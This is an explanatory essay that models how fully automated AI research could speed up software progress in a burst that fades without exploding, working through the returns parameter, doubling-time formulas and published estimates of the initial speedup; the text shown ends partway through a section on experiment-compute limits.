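# How Large a Temporary Speedup Automated AI Research Could Bring Without an Intelligence Explosion

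## Why AI research can speed up even when the feedback loop is too weak to explode

If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, the research labour going into better algorithms would jump, because a company can run far more copies of an AI system than it can hire researchers. Better algorithms would then make the automated researchers more numerous and more capable. If this feedback loop made progress faster and faster without any additional computing power, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. The loop may be too weak for that, in which case each improvement would take longer to find than the one before. But there would still be a temporary speedup, because the slowing would start from a pace well above the one human researchers had kept up.

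AI already does some of the work of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports that AI systems are increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies, and that some observers see this as evidence that full automation is coming.

Earlier debate about full automation focused on the extremes. Davidson and Houlden review it in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it plausible that AI would go from human-level to superintelligent within days or weeks. In 2025, Erdil and Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, of algorithmic progress. Eth and Davidson gave the middle case its first proper treatment in March 2025, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence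 Explosion?* They mainly asked whether the loop would explode, which they thought at least decently likely, but they pointed out that even a "fizzle", their name for the other outcome, could bring fast progress for some time. Davidson and Houlden followed in August 2025 with a model of how fast and how far software would improve. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt later argued that full automation would greatly speed up progress even without an explosion. Davidson credits him with the point in *Speed-up calculator*, which offers a tool for calculating the size of the effect.

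### The feedback loop

Software here means everything that makes AI better except more computing power: algorithms, training data, training methods, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a model. Some software improvements make an existing level of performance cheaper, and others make higher levels possible. Eth and Davidson give the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly an example of the first kind and the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example of the second. The two kinds overlap, because a developer who finds a more efficient way to train a model can use the savings to train a larger one.

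Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a developer doubles its chips and halves the computation its algorithms need for the same result, its effective compute quadruples. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute in AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year.

Software research has two main inputs. Research labour (L) is the cognitive work, by humans or AI systems, of thinking up improvements, writing code and interpreting results. Experiment compute (C) is the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. Experiment compute matters because good ideas about AI are hard to recognise without trying them out. The researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected it to be a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour.

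AI research is fully automated when AI systems do all the cognitive work of improving AI that human researchers did before. This definition leaves the amount of labour open, since a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million much better ones. Davidson and Houlden therefore assume that each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that are as capable as that researcher and think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold.

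Once AI research is fully automated, its labour supply depends on software. Better software lets the same chips run more or better automated researchers, which then improve the software further. To isolate this loop's effect, both Forethought papers assume that computing power stays constant after full automation. Compute for experiments therefore doesn't grow, and labour is the only research input that increases as software improves.

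### What the returns parameter measures

As software improves, the number of automated researchers grows, but the easier improvements are made first and the remaining ones take more work. The returns parameter, r, measures the balance between these two effects. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles, with experiment compute held fixed.

"Cumulative" refers to all the work done so far, not the size of the current workforce. Suppose a field has put in 1,000 researcher-years. Another 1,000 doubles the total. If r is 2, software doubles twice and ends up four times as good. If r is 1, it doubles once. If r is 0.6, it improves only about 1.5-fold, and a full doubling requires a total of about 3,200 researcher-years.

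After full automation, a doubling of software also doubles the research labour available. If the next doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the last (the threshold, r = 1), the larger workforce finishes it in the same time and software grows at a steady exponential rate. Progress accelerates if the next doubling needs less than twice the work (r > 1) and slows if it needs more (r < 1).

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. A fixed stock of hardware runs one AI system, an "AGI", that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two AGIs, which write two papers a month. In the case where progress fizzles, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so the second needs six and the third eighteen. This corresponds to an r of about 0.63. In the case where progress explodes, each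 doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 1.7. The table below extends both cases to a fourth doubling and adds a variant of the fizzle that starts with eight AGIs.

| Doubling of software | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle, starting with 1 AGI | Fizzle, starting with 8 AGIs | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion, starting with 1 AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
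| First | 2 | 2 months | 0.25 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 6 | 3 months | 0.38 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 months | 0.56 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |
| Fourth | 54 | 6.8 months | 0.84 months | 6.8 | 0.84 months |

### A low r does not mean a small speedup

AI research can speed up even when r is below 1, because r sets the ratio between successive doubling times, not the length of the first one. In the table, starting with eight AGIs leaves r unchanged, so each doubling in the fizzle still takes 50% longer than the one before. But every doubling takes an eighth of the time it took with one AGI.

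Progress that eventually fizzles can even be faster at first than progress that explodes. The eight-AGI fizzle completes four doublings in about two months, while the one-AGI explosion completes one. The explosion overtakes it only after more than six months. Over a long enough period, an r above 1 produces more progress (until software nears its limits), but r alone is a poor guide to the first six months.

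The initial pace depends on how much research labour automation adds and how much that labour can achieve with the available experiments. Eth and Davidson expect automation to add a lot of labour, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A developer can therefore run an enormous number of copies of the finished model on its training hardware. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland make the case for a large jump without estimating r. They imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as today's laboratories but fewer researchers and much less time to work. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a company with a vast number of fast automated researchers to make much more.

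A low r does not guarantee a burst either. If experiments limited progress almost completely, extra labour would add little at any value of r. Labour might also be scarce at first. Eth and Davidson consider that the first fully automated researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect the computation needed to fall soon afterwards.

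Eth and Davidson give an example with r = 0.7 in which software takes one month to double just after full automation. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the yearly improvement of the most capable AI systems at the time they wrote, which came from better hardware and higher spending as well as software. In their example, software alone would bring a similar improvement, starting from systems that could already do all of AI research.

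### The example in numbers

Suppose r = 0.6 and software doubled every 3 months before AI contributed noticeably to research. Full automation raises this baseline pace 8-fold, the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 32, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Each later doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so the next four take about 13, 15, 17 and 20 days. After these five doublings, which take about 11 weeks in total, software is 32 times as good as it was at full automation, whereas at the baseline pace it would not yet have doubled once. The sixth doubling takes about 23 days, twice as long as the first, so the pace has dropped from 8 times the baseline to 4 times.

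The figure of 15% is smaller than the 35% by which each doubling lengthened in the previous case, even though r was higher there. This is because the two calculations make different assumptions about how much additional researchers speed up the work. Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a month. Davidson and Houlden allow for duplicated effort and the limits that experiments impose, using a second parameter, the parallel-labour exponent p. This is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when parallel research labour doubles instantly. Their central value for p is 0.3, so doubling the labour raises the pace by 23%.

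For a given r, a weaker response to labour makes progress fade more slowly, because it implies that improvements also become harder to find more gradually. In the example, the labour that comes with each doubling would by itself raise the pace by 23%. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, and without the added labour the next doubling would take 41% longer. Together, these effects make each doubling take 15% longer than the last.

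Estimating the size of such a burst requires estimates of the initial speedup (f), the rate at which it fades, and the total gain, which is the factor by which software improves before progress returns to its baseline pace. The initial speedup determines how far the pace has to fall, and the rate of fading depends on r and p together. The total gain follows from the initial speedup and the rate of fading unless other factors interfere. For example, software has limits of its own, and AI systems short of full automation may already have found many of the easier improvements. If computing power keeps growing, part of the speedup lasts. In Davidson's calculator, the contribution of the feedback loop is proportional to 1/(1 − r).

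### Two units for software

The literature measures software progress in two units that give very different numbers for the same progress, so a statement such as "software improved 32-fold" means little unless the reader knows which unit it uses.

Training efficiency, the more familiar unit, doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level of capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated a doubling time of 8 or 9 months. Davidson and Houlden shorten this to 6 months to account for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolding, which Epoch's estimate leaves out.

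Their model, however, measures software in equivalents of parallel researchers. Software doubles in this unit when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of an AI system, or when another improvement helps research as much as doubling the copies would. A doubling of training efficiency is worth more than one such doubling, because it lets a developer train a model with twice the effective compute, and the resulting gain in ability is more useful than running twice as many copies of the old model. How much more is uncertain. Davidson and Houlden cite small machine-learning experiments that suggest about 1.7 doublings of parallel researchers for each doubling of training efficiency, and studies of human productivity that suggest about 2.5. They settle on 2, so a doubling time of 6 months for training efficiency becomes 3 months for software.

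One year of progress at the baseline pace is therefore four doublings (a factor of 16, or about 1.2 OOMs) when measured in parallel-researcher equivalents, but two doublings (a factor of 4, or about 0.6 OOMs) when measured in training efficiency. Likewise, the 32-fold improvement in the first eleven weeks of the example is less than 6-fold in training efficiency, even though the AI systems are the same.

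The choice of unit also affects r, because r counts doublings of software. Evidence that gives an r of 1.4 in training efficiency gives 2.8 in parallel-researcher equivalents. Combining an r in one unit with a doubling time or a number of OOMs in the other can double or halve the number of OOMs in the answer. Halving a gain of four OOMs, for example, reduces it from ten-thousandfold to a hundredfold. The example uses parallel-researcher equivalents throughout, so its 3-month baseline doubling time depends on the conversion factor of 2, which is uncertain. A factor of 1.7 would give a baseline of about 3.5 months, and a factor of 2.5 would give about 2.4 months.

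## Calculating how fast the speedup fades and how much it adds

The doubling times in the example come from an equation of motion, which gives the speed of progress at any moment from the state of the software at that moment. The equation is part of a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 (Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*). Davidson and Houlden apply it to AI research in their Forethought paper. As long as experiment compute and r stay constant, the baseline pace, f, p and r determine the whole burst.

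### The equation of motion

Software improves at a speed, dS/dt, that depends on the research effort R and on how good the software already is:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1 − β)

Research effort combines labour with experiment compute:

R = (b · L)^α · (c · C)^(1 − α)

After full automation, labour is proportional to software:

L = d · S

The constants a, b, c and d set the units and the starting pace. The exponents determine how the pace changes afterwards.

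| Symbol | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| λ | How well research effort adds up when people or AI systems work in parallel (below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work) | 0.6 |
| α | The weight of labour, relative to experiment compute, in research effort | 0.5 |
| β | How quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better | 0.5 |
| p = λα | How many times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.3 |
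| r = λα/β | How many times software doubles when cumulative labour doubles | 0.6 |

The values of λ and α are the ones behind Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of p, and β then follows from choosing r = 0.6. (In the example r equals λ, but only because α and β happen to be equal.)

λα/β is the same r as in the verbal definition, though this is not obvious. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates the same law of motion and finds that software raised to the power β, S^β, grows in line with cumulative research, after allowing for duplication. If the workforce grows at a steady percentage rate while experiment compute stays fixed, current and cumulative labour double together. S^β then grows as L^p, where p = λα, so r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of labour, is p/β.

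The formula for research effort multiplies labour by compute, which assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though in ever larger amounts. Davidson and Houlden flag this assumption as important. If labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, α would shrink as the automated workforce outgrew its computing power. Both p and r would then fall during the burst, and progress would fade sooner than the calculations below imply.

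### How much longer each doubling takes

Dividing dS/dt by S gives the growth rate of software, which is the pace of progress in percentage terms. If we substitute the expressions for R and L and fold everything constant into one number, we get:

growth rate = constant × S^(p − β)

A doubling takes ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so each time software doubles, the doubling time grows by a factor of 2^(β − p). Since β = p/r, the exponent β − p equals p(1/r − 1). This gives Davidson and Houlden's rule:

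next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

We write δ for the exponent p(1/r − 1). In the example, δ = 0.3 × (1/0.6 − 1) = 0.2, and 2^0.2 is about 1.15, which is why each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition as an elasticity, the percentage by which dS/dt rises when S rises by 1%. This elasticity is the sum of the feedback from each route by which software affects its own progress. In the example, existing software contributes 1 − β = 0.5 directly and p = 0.3 through the labour it supplies, for a total of 0.8. An elasticity of exactly 1 would give steady exponential growth. At 0.8, doubling software raises the improvement per month by only 74%, so the percentage growth rate falls. The paper calls this "fizzling out", which is slightly misleading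 because, in absolute terms, software still gains more each month than the month before.

The same rule describes acceleration if δ is negative. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) leave out experiment compute and take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from estimates for three areas of AI research. Under these assumptions, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

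### From doublings to a smooth curve

Davidson and Houlden's simulation advances one doubling at a time and keeps the pace constant during each doubling. A smooth version lets the pace fall continuously. That version, and the formulas and figures below that depend on it, are newly derived from the published equation.

Set S = 1 at full automation, and let g₀ be the baseline growth rate. For software that doubles every 3 months, g₀ is ln 2 divided by 3, or 0.231 per month. Just after full automation the growth rate is f times as high, and from then on it falls in proportion to S^(−δ). The equation of motion becomes:

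dS/dt = f g₀ · S^(1 − δ)

Collecting the S terms on one side gives S^(δ − 1) dS = f g₀ dt. Integrating from the moment of full automation gives (S^δ − 1)/δ = f g₀ t, and solving for S gives:

S(t) = (1 + δ f g₀ t)^(1/δ)

The pace at time t is f g₀ · S^(−δ), which is:

pace(t) = f g₀ / (1 + δ f g₀ t)

Ord's solution to the equation dA/dt = k·A^r matches the power of 1/δ in the formula for S(t). His r is the growth exponent (1 − δ in the notation used here), not the returns parameter. He finds that A grows as the square of time when r is 0.5, and as time to the power of 1,000 when r is 0.999. In the example, software eventually grows as the fifth power of time, which is slower than any exponential but never levels off.

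The pace first halves at t = 1/(δ f g₀) and halves again at t = 3/(δ f g₀), so the second halving takes twice as long as the first. Each later halving also takes twice as long as the one before it. In the example, the pace drops from 8 times the baseline to 4 times in 2.7 months, to 2 times in another 5.4 months, and to the baseline in a further 10.8 months. Software doubles 1/δ times during each halving, or five times in the example. Most of the gain therefore comes early, because the first five doublings take less than three months and the last five take almost eleven.

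The smooth version is slightly slower than the simulation because its pace already starts to drop during each doubling. Its first doubling takes about 12 days instead of 11, and its pace first halves after just under 12 weeks instead of 11. When progress accelerates, the smooth version is faster instead. Chan and colleagues also add up doublings one at a time, with the first taking 4.5 months, and find that nine take about 17 months, while the smooth formula gives about 15. Both differences are small compared with the uncertainty about f and r.

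### The total gain

The burst is over when the pace has fallen back to the baseline, so that f · S^(−δ) = 1. The total gain is therefore:

total gain = f^(1/δ)

In the example this is 8^5 = 32,768, or about 4.5 OOMs. It takes fifteen doublings.

Tadepalli's model allows another check, although in it humans always keep some share of the tasks. Below the threshold, he finds that each additional 1% of cumulative research eventually changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, a fall of 0.4% when r is 0.6. Cumulative research therefore has to grow 181-fold for the growth rate to fall 8-fold. Software raised to the power β should then have grown 181-fold as well, and the square root of 32,768 is indeed 181.

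The total gain is easier to understand in terms of labour. Suppose the whole initial speedup comes from a J-fold increase in parallel labour. Then f = J^p, and an 8-fold speedup with p = 0.3 requires 1,024 times as much labour, or ten doublings. To hold the pace steady, labour must double 1/r times whenever software doubles, which is 1.67 times in the example. Better software supplies one of those doublings. The remaining 0.67 has to come out of the surplus that automation created, and a surplus of ten doublings covers fifteen such shortfalls. In general:

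total gain = J^(r/(1 − r))

The parallel-labour exponent p affects how long the burst takes but not how far software advances in total. With 1,024 times the labour and r = 0.6, the same fifteen doublings take about 11 months if p is 0.6, 19 months if it is 0.3, and 28 months if it is 0.15. The initial speedups in these cases are 64, 8 and 2.8. Duplicated work and scarce experiments lower p, so they make the burst slower and longer.

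However, this works only if we know how much labour automation adds. If we start from an estimate of f instead, p makes a large difference. An 8-fold speedup gives a total gain of 2.3 OOMs if p is 0.6 and 6.8 OOMs if p is 0.2. When p is 0.2, labour contributes so little to the pace that an 8-fold speedup requires a labour surplus of about 33,000-fold, which takes a long time to use up. The formula with J also leaves out any speedup from AI systems that think faster than people, which raises the pace without the duplication that extra researchers bring. If AI systems do think faster, f^(1/δ) is the safer formula.

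Here p varies while r stays the same, even though p is part of the definition of r. Davidson and Houlden do the same, arguing that their best evidence is about r, which they estimate by comparing the growth of research output with the growth of research inputs. If p is higher, β must be higher too for the model to still fit that evidence.

The labour calculation can also separate the effect of the initial jump from that of the feedback loop. If a company's research labour rises 1,024-fold and then stays there, because the company never gives its automated researchers the improved software, the pace falls in proportion to S^(−β). It returns to the baseline once software has improved by a factor of J^r. In the example, where r = 0.6, that is a 64-fold gain (1.8 OOMs) and takes less than 8 months. With the feedback loop, the gain is 4.5 OOMs, so the jump alone accounts for 40% of the OOMs. The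 loop multiplies the number of OOMs by 1/(1 − r), which also determines the feedback term in Davidson's calculator.

### How long the burst lasts

Setting the pace equal to g₀ and solving for t gives the time until the pace returns to the baseline:

duration = (1 − 1/f)/(δ g₀)

In the example, the burst lasts about 19 months. The initial speedup f appears only in the term 1/f, which is already small at f = 8. An initial speedup of 32 lengthens the burst to 21 months, and an infinite one would still keep it under 22. The last halving of the speed of progress, from twice the baseline to the baseline, takes 10.8 months no matter how fast progress was at the start. A larger initial speedup adds little time because it only adds halvings at the beginning, when they are short. Starting at 32 times the baseline instead of 8 adds two halvings, which together take two months, and software doubles ten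 times in those months.

So f mostly affects how much software improves and hardly affects how long the burst lasts. The baseline pace affects only the burst's length. If software had been doubling every 6 months beforehand, with r and p unchanged, the burst would take twice as long and add exactly as much.

### Results for different values of r and f

The table applies the formulas to three values of r and to the bottom, middle and top of Davidson and Houlden's range for f. Every case uses p = 0.3 and a baseline doubling time of 3 months. For comparison, the baseline pace would give four doublings in the first year.

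| r | f | Total gain (OOMs) | Total gain (doublings) | Months until the pace first halves | Months until the pace is back at the baseline | Doublings in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8 | 7.7 |
| **0.6** | **8** | **4.5** | **15** | **2.7** | **19** | **12.2** |
| 0.8 | 8 | 12.0 | 40 | 7.2 | 50 | 18.8 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10.8 | 11 | 5.4 |
| 0.6 | 32 | 7.5 | 25 | 0.7 | 21 | 21.1 |

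Raising r from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the total gain in OOMs by six, but the number of doublings in the first year by only about 2.5. The initial speedup, f, matters most for the first year after full automation. Raising it from 2 to 32 increases the number of doublings that year from 5.4 to 21.1. But r matters at least as much as f for how far software eventually gets.

The first-year figure for r = 0.4 includes almost four months in which progress is slower than before automation. By the end of the year, the pace has fallen to about 0.7 times the baseline. It can fall below the baseline because the company's supply of computing power and researchers was growing during the baseline period, whereas the model holds computing power fixed from full automation onward.

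The total gain includes progress that would have happened anyway. At the baseline pace, software would have doubled about 6 times in the 19 months of the main example, so the burst puts it a little under 9 doublings (2.6 OOMs) ahead of where it would have been.

### Delays from retraining

The smooth equation assumes that every improvement reaches the automated researchers immediately. But some improvements only take effect when the company trains a new model, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can currently take 3 months or more. If the researchers in the example received no improvements during the first 3 months, their labour would stay constant for that time, and software would improve about 14-fold instead of 42-fold. This is probably too pessimistic because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a company can also upgrade an existing model repeatedly with further training and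 better tools. They consider it unclear how far such methods can go.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the initial speedup already accounts for retraining, so counting the full delay again would overstate its effect. In their analysis, retraining also makes the pace fade more gradually. Developers have to use some of their software improvements to shorten training runs while progress accelerates, but as it slows they can let the runs lengthen again and get better models out of them. In the example, each halving of the pace would then take six doublings instead of five, which would raise the total gain from 4.5 to 5.4 OOMs, and the burst would last about 23 months. Across their full range of assumptions, including values of r above 1, Davidson and Houlden find that retraining makes little difference to the results.

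### Why the formula fails near the threshold

The total gain grows without bound as r approaches 1, because δ approaches zero and each doubling takes only slightly longer than the last. With f = 8 and p = 0.3, the formula gives 27 OOMs at r = 0.9, 57 OOMs at 0.95 and almost 300 OOMs at 0.99. At r = 1, the pace never returns to the baseline.

These totals are so large because the burst lasts so long. It takes more than nine years to end at r = 0.9 and about a century at r = 0.99. The first-year totals are much less extreme, rising from 18.8 doublings at r = 0.8 to 24 at r = 0.9 and 32 at r = 1. The first year matters most for a burst of this kind, and its total doesn't change suddenly at the threshold of r = 1.

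The equation has no ceiling, so a gain of 57 OOMs should not be read as a forecast. Ord explains that the missing ceiling is a by-product of the equation's mathematical form. Diminishing returns in such models work the same way at every scale, so they can slow progress but never stop it. Slightly different equations easily produce a plateau. He compares the situation to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process well but turns out to be the lower part of an S-curve. Davidson and Houlden add a ceiling by letting r decline as software approaches its effective limits.

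Progress could also stall earlier because it is uneven. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up work on one part of an AI system while another part limits the whole system. Suppose a system's total compute is the sum of what two processes use, and AI research improves only one of them. If that process uses half of the compute, overall efficiency can at most double. If it uses 99%, efficiency can rise at most 100-fold, far below the 32,768-fold gain in the example. Fully automated research would by definition cover both processes, but it might not be equally good at both. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, as in making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new architectures.

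A constant r is therefore more believable for the first few doublings than for the last. Small errors in measuring r also matter, since changing it from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the total gain from 12 to 27 OOMs. Ord warns that the available measurements of AI progress are too rough to settle what happens this close to a borderline. When r is above about 0.8, the formulas are probably still useful for the first year, but the total gain depends mainly on limits that they leave out.

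## Estimating the initial jump in research pace

The formulas for the burst take the initial speedup, f, as given. No company has fully automated its AI research, so nobody can measure f yet. METR (2025), an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, notes that people disagree significantly about what even existing measurements of AI's research abilities imply. Researchers have estimated f from simple models, surveys and thought experiments. Most of their estimates lie between 5 and 30, but f could be much lower if progress depends heavily on computing power for experiments.

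### Why speed counts for more than numbers

In Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper, replacing each researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast multiplies research labour by 900 but raises the pace of progress by much less.

One reason is that the company has no more computing power for experiments than before. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight (α = 0.5, as in the example), multiplying labour by some factor multiplies the pace only by the square root of that factor.

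The other reason is duplicated work, which affects extra copies but not extra speed. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast can learn from each result before choosing the next idea. Thirty researchers working side by side start from the same results and often pursue the same ideas. With λ = 0.6, Davidson and Houlden count 30 copies as only 30^0.6, or 7.7, researchers' worth of labour. The two contributions to the pace are then:

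30 copies: 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 30^0.3 ≈ 2.8

30 times the speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5

Together they give an initial speedup of about 15.

The same 900-fold increase in labour could give a very different f, depending on how much of it comes from extra copies and how much from faster thinking. If it consisted entirely of copies working at human speed, the pace would rise only 7.7-fold. One copy of each researcher thinking 900 times as fast would raise it 30-fold. Estimating f therefore requires knowing this split as well as how many human researchers the automated workforce is worth. The split also explains why the example needed 1,024 times as much labour for an 8-fold speedup, since all of it was parallel, while 900 times as much gives a 15-fold speedup here.

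The automated researchers also need computing power. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that a company uses a fifth of its chips to run them. If those chips were taken from experiments, the pace would be about 11% lower, and the speedup would be between 13 and 14 times instead of 15.

### What AI researchers expect

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the same case of 30 copies at 30 times human speed. It asked them to assume that computing power kept growing at its recent rate and that the copies came with their own chips. The interviewees first reconsidered a project that had taken them at least a month, then estimated how quickly several years of normal progress would happen, and finally judged sources of efficiency one by one.

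Their estimates of the overall pace ranged from about 2 to 20 times the current one, with a geometric mean of 5. One researcher thought three years of progress would take two years, while another thought sixty years of progress would take three. These answers cover all AI progress, of which Davidson and Houlden attribute half to software, so they double the mean to get a 10-fold speedup in software. (If the other half, from computing power, continued at its old pace, the exact figure would be 9.)

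The answers about individual sources were higher, with a geometric mean of 14, or 28 for software alone. The sources included experiments without bugs, better experimental design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. But the researchers disagreed widely. One expected gains of 5% to 20% from each of these four sources, which multiply to about 1.5-fold, while another gave ranges whose lowest values multiply to 400-fold. These products are rough because most of the figures apply only to the experimental part of a project. Even so, the answers differ so much that their average is weak evidence.

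The interviewees also estimated progress over several years, whereas f is the pace at the start. One researcher thought three years of progress would take less than four months but ten years' worth would take three or four years. This fits a burst that starts at about ten times the normal pace and then fades. Another thought three years of progress would take one year and ten years' worth would take one or two, which fits acceleration. The sample is small, and Forethought found the interviewees through its professional networks. It considers them most representative of researchers who expect relatively quick progress.

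### Working with less computing power

A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast but has the same chips gets only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. We can therefore learn something about automated researchers by asking human researchers how they would cope with less computing power. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a research supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, uses this approach.

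Kokotajlo and Lifland polled six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the computing power. They suspected that researchers at leading AI companies depend more on computing power, so they lowered the figure to 40%, then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power. Thinking 30 times as fast would then speed up research about 7-fold (30 × 0.22). They multiplied this by 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6) to account for the 30 copies, which gives a total speedup of about 21-fold. They estimated this factor by listing ways extra labour could make better use of scarce experiments.

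This result is close to the 15 from the simple model partly because the reasoning is so similar. Keeping 40% of one's speed with a tenth of the computing power corresponds to a weight of 0.4 on experiment compute and 0.6 on labour. The adjustment from 60% to 40%, which rests on a guess about how six safety researchers differ from their colleagues at leading companies, halves the result. Without it, the factor for speed would be about 14 and the total about 42.

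### Adding up the sources of speedup

Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate the speedup source by source for two kinds of AI system. The less capable kind, a "superhuman coder", matches the best human programmers, works 30 times as fast and exists in 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. People still choose the experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would become about 100 times as fast, but the researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to do next. The gains therefore come from using the chips better:

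- Giving more computing power to the most valuable project, since its team can now write code fast enough to use it: 1.5 to 3 times
- Running smaller experiments where possible: 1.2 to 2 times
- Catching bugs and stopping experiments early: 1.2 to 2 times
- Testing more in each experiment: 1.1 to 1.5 times
- Blind spots that identical copies share: 0.8 to 1 times

These combine to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5.

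The more capable kind, a "superhuman AI researcher", also matches the best humans at choosing experiments. Seven further factors, including 2 to 8 for having many more minds choose experiments and 1.5 to 5 for choosing them more skilfully, raise the total to 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is too high and use 25 instead. Because the factors are multiplied, small errors compound quickly. If each of the seven is 50% too high, their product is about 17 times too high, which is roughly the ratio of 417 to 25.

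Their figure of 25 comes mainly from two other calculations. One starts from the 21 above, multiplies it by 2.5 because every automated researcher would be as good as the company's best, and then lowers the result for lack of diversity, giving 26. The other starts from the answers of Forethought's five interviewees and gives 24. The figure of 25 therefore adds little independent support to the estimates that already use those interviews.

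| Method | Initial speedup in software progress |
|---|---|
| Simple model with 30 copies at 30 times human speed | 15 |
| Five researchers, asked about the overall pace | 10 |
| Five researchers, asked about each source | 28 |
| Progress with less computing power | 21 |
| Source by source, superhuman coder | 5 |
| Source by source, superhuman AI researcher | 417 |

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32 for f, with a median of 8, although all but one of these estimates are above 8. They deliberately err on the low side because earlier AI systems may already have found some of the easier improvements before full automation. They consider each doubling within the range equally likely, so f has a 25% chance of being between 2 and 4 and the same chance of being between 16 and 32. They chose the bounds by judgement and stress that others could reasonably disagree.

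### The slow-corporation argument

It is hard to imagine how researchers 30 times as fast as any human would work, so Greenblatt and Lifland start with slower researchers, whose difficulties are easier to picture.

They compare three companies. The normal one has 4,000 researchers, ten million H100 chips (a widely used AI chip from Nvidia) and a year to work. The slow one has only a week and 800 researchers, none better than the median researcher at today's leading companies, but it has enough extra chips to use the same total computing power as the normal one. The argument's first premise is that the slow company would achieve much less. Greenblatt guesses that the normal company could match the slow company's results in at most a tenth of a year.

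The automated company has 200,000 researchers, all as good as the best humans, and they think so fast that a year gives them 50 years of working time. It has the same total computing power as the other two companies. The second premise is that going from the normal company to the automated one speeds up progress at least as much as going from the slow company to the normal one. If both premises are true, automation speeds up progress at least 10-fold. Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold.

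The second premise assumes that nothing is special about the speed at which humans think. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as much computing power. To them, a normal human company would be much faster than their own, as the automated company would be to us. The aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help, and we have no obvious reason to think our own position is different.

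The simple model gives almost the same numbers. Ignoring differences in ability, it gives about 11 (50^0.5 × 5^0.3) for the step from the slow company to the normal one and about 23 (50^0.5 × 50^0.3) for the next step. This doesn't confirm the argument, because the model uses the same exponents at every scale and so assumes the symmetry that Greenblatt and Lifland argue for.

The two steps might differ in several ways. Adding people probably helps less when a company already has many of them. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by making the second increase in staff 50-fold and the first only 5-fold. The two increases are worth about the same if the exponent for parallel labour falls from 0.7 to 0.3. People also need time to get started, so with only a week the slow company might do badly for reasons that don't apply to the others. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving it two weeks instead.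 The slow company also loses its best researchers, who matter most, while the automated company mainly improves on the average ones.

The most serious objection is that companies already balance their spending on researchers and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm, which would produce much less with 100 times less water but hardly any more with 100 times more water unless it also had more land. They doubt that AI research is like this, because it has kept working as the computing power used in it has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012. Companies also can't buy much faster or much better researchers, so the present balance doesn't show that such researchers would help little.

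This reply is only partly convincing. The growth in computing power took more than a decade, during which researchers changed their methods to suit it. It also made chips more plentiful relative to labour, whereas automation would suddenly make them scarcer. The automated company has 2,500 times less computing power per hour of research work than the normal one. Fast-thinking researchers might adapt to this quickly, but we can't tell from the history of AI how much they could achieve.

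### How experiments could cap the speedup

In the simple model, enough labour can make the pace as fast as we like. Economists often use a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function, in which a parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If we set C, L and the pace to 1 before automation and give both inputs equal weight, the formula is:

pace = (½ C^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

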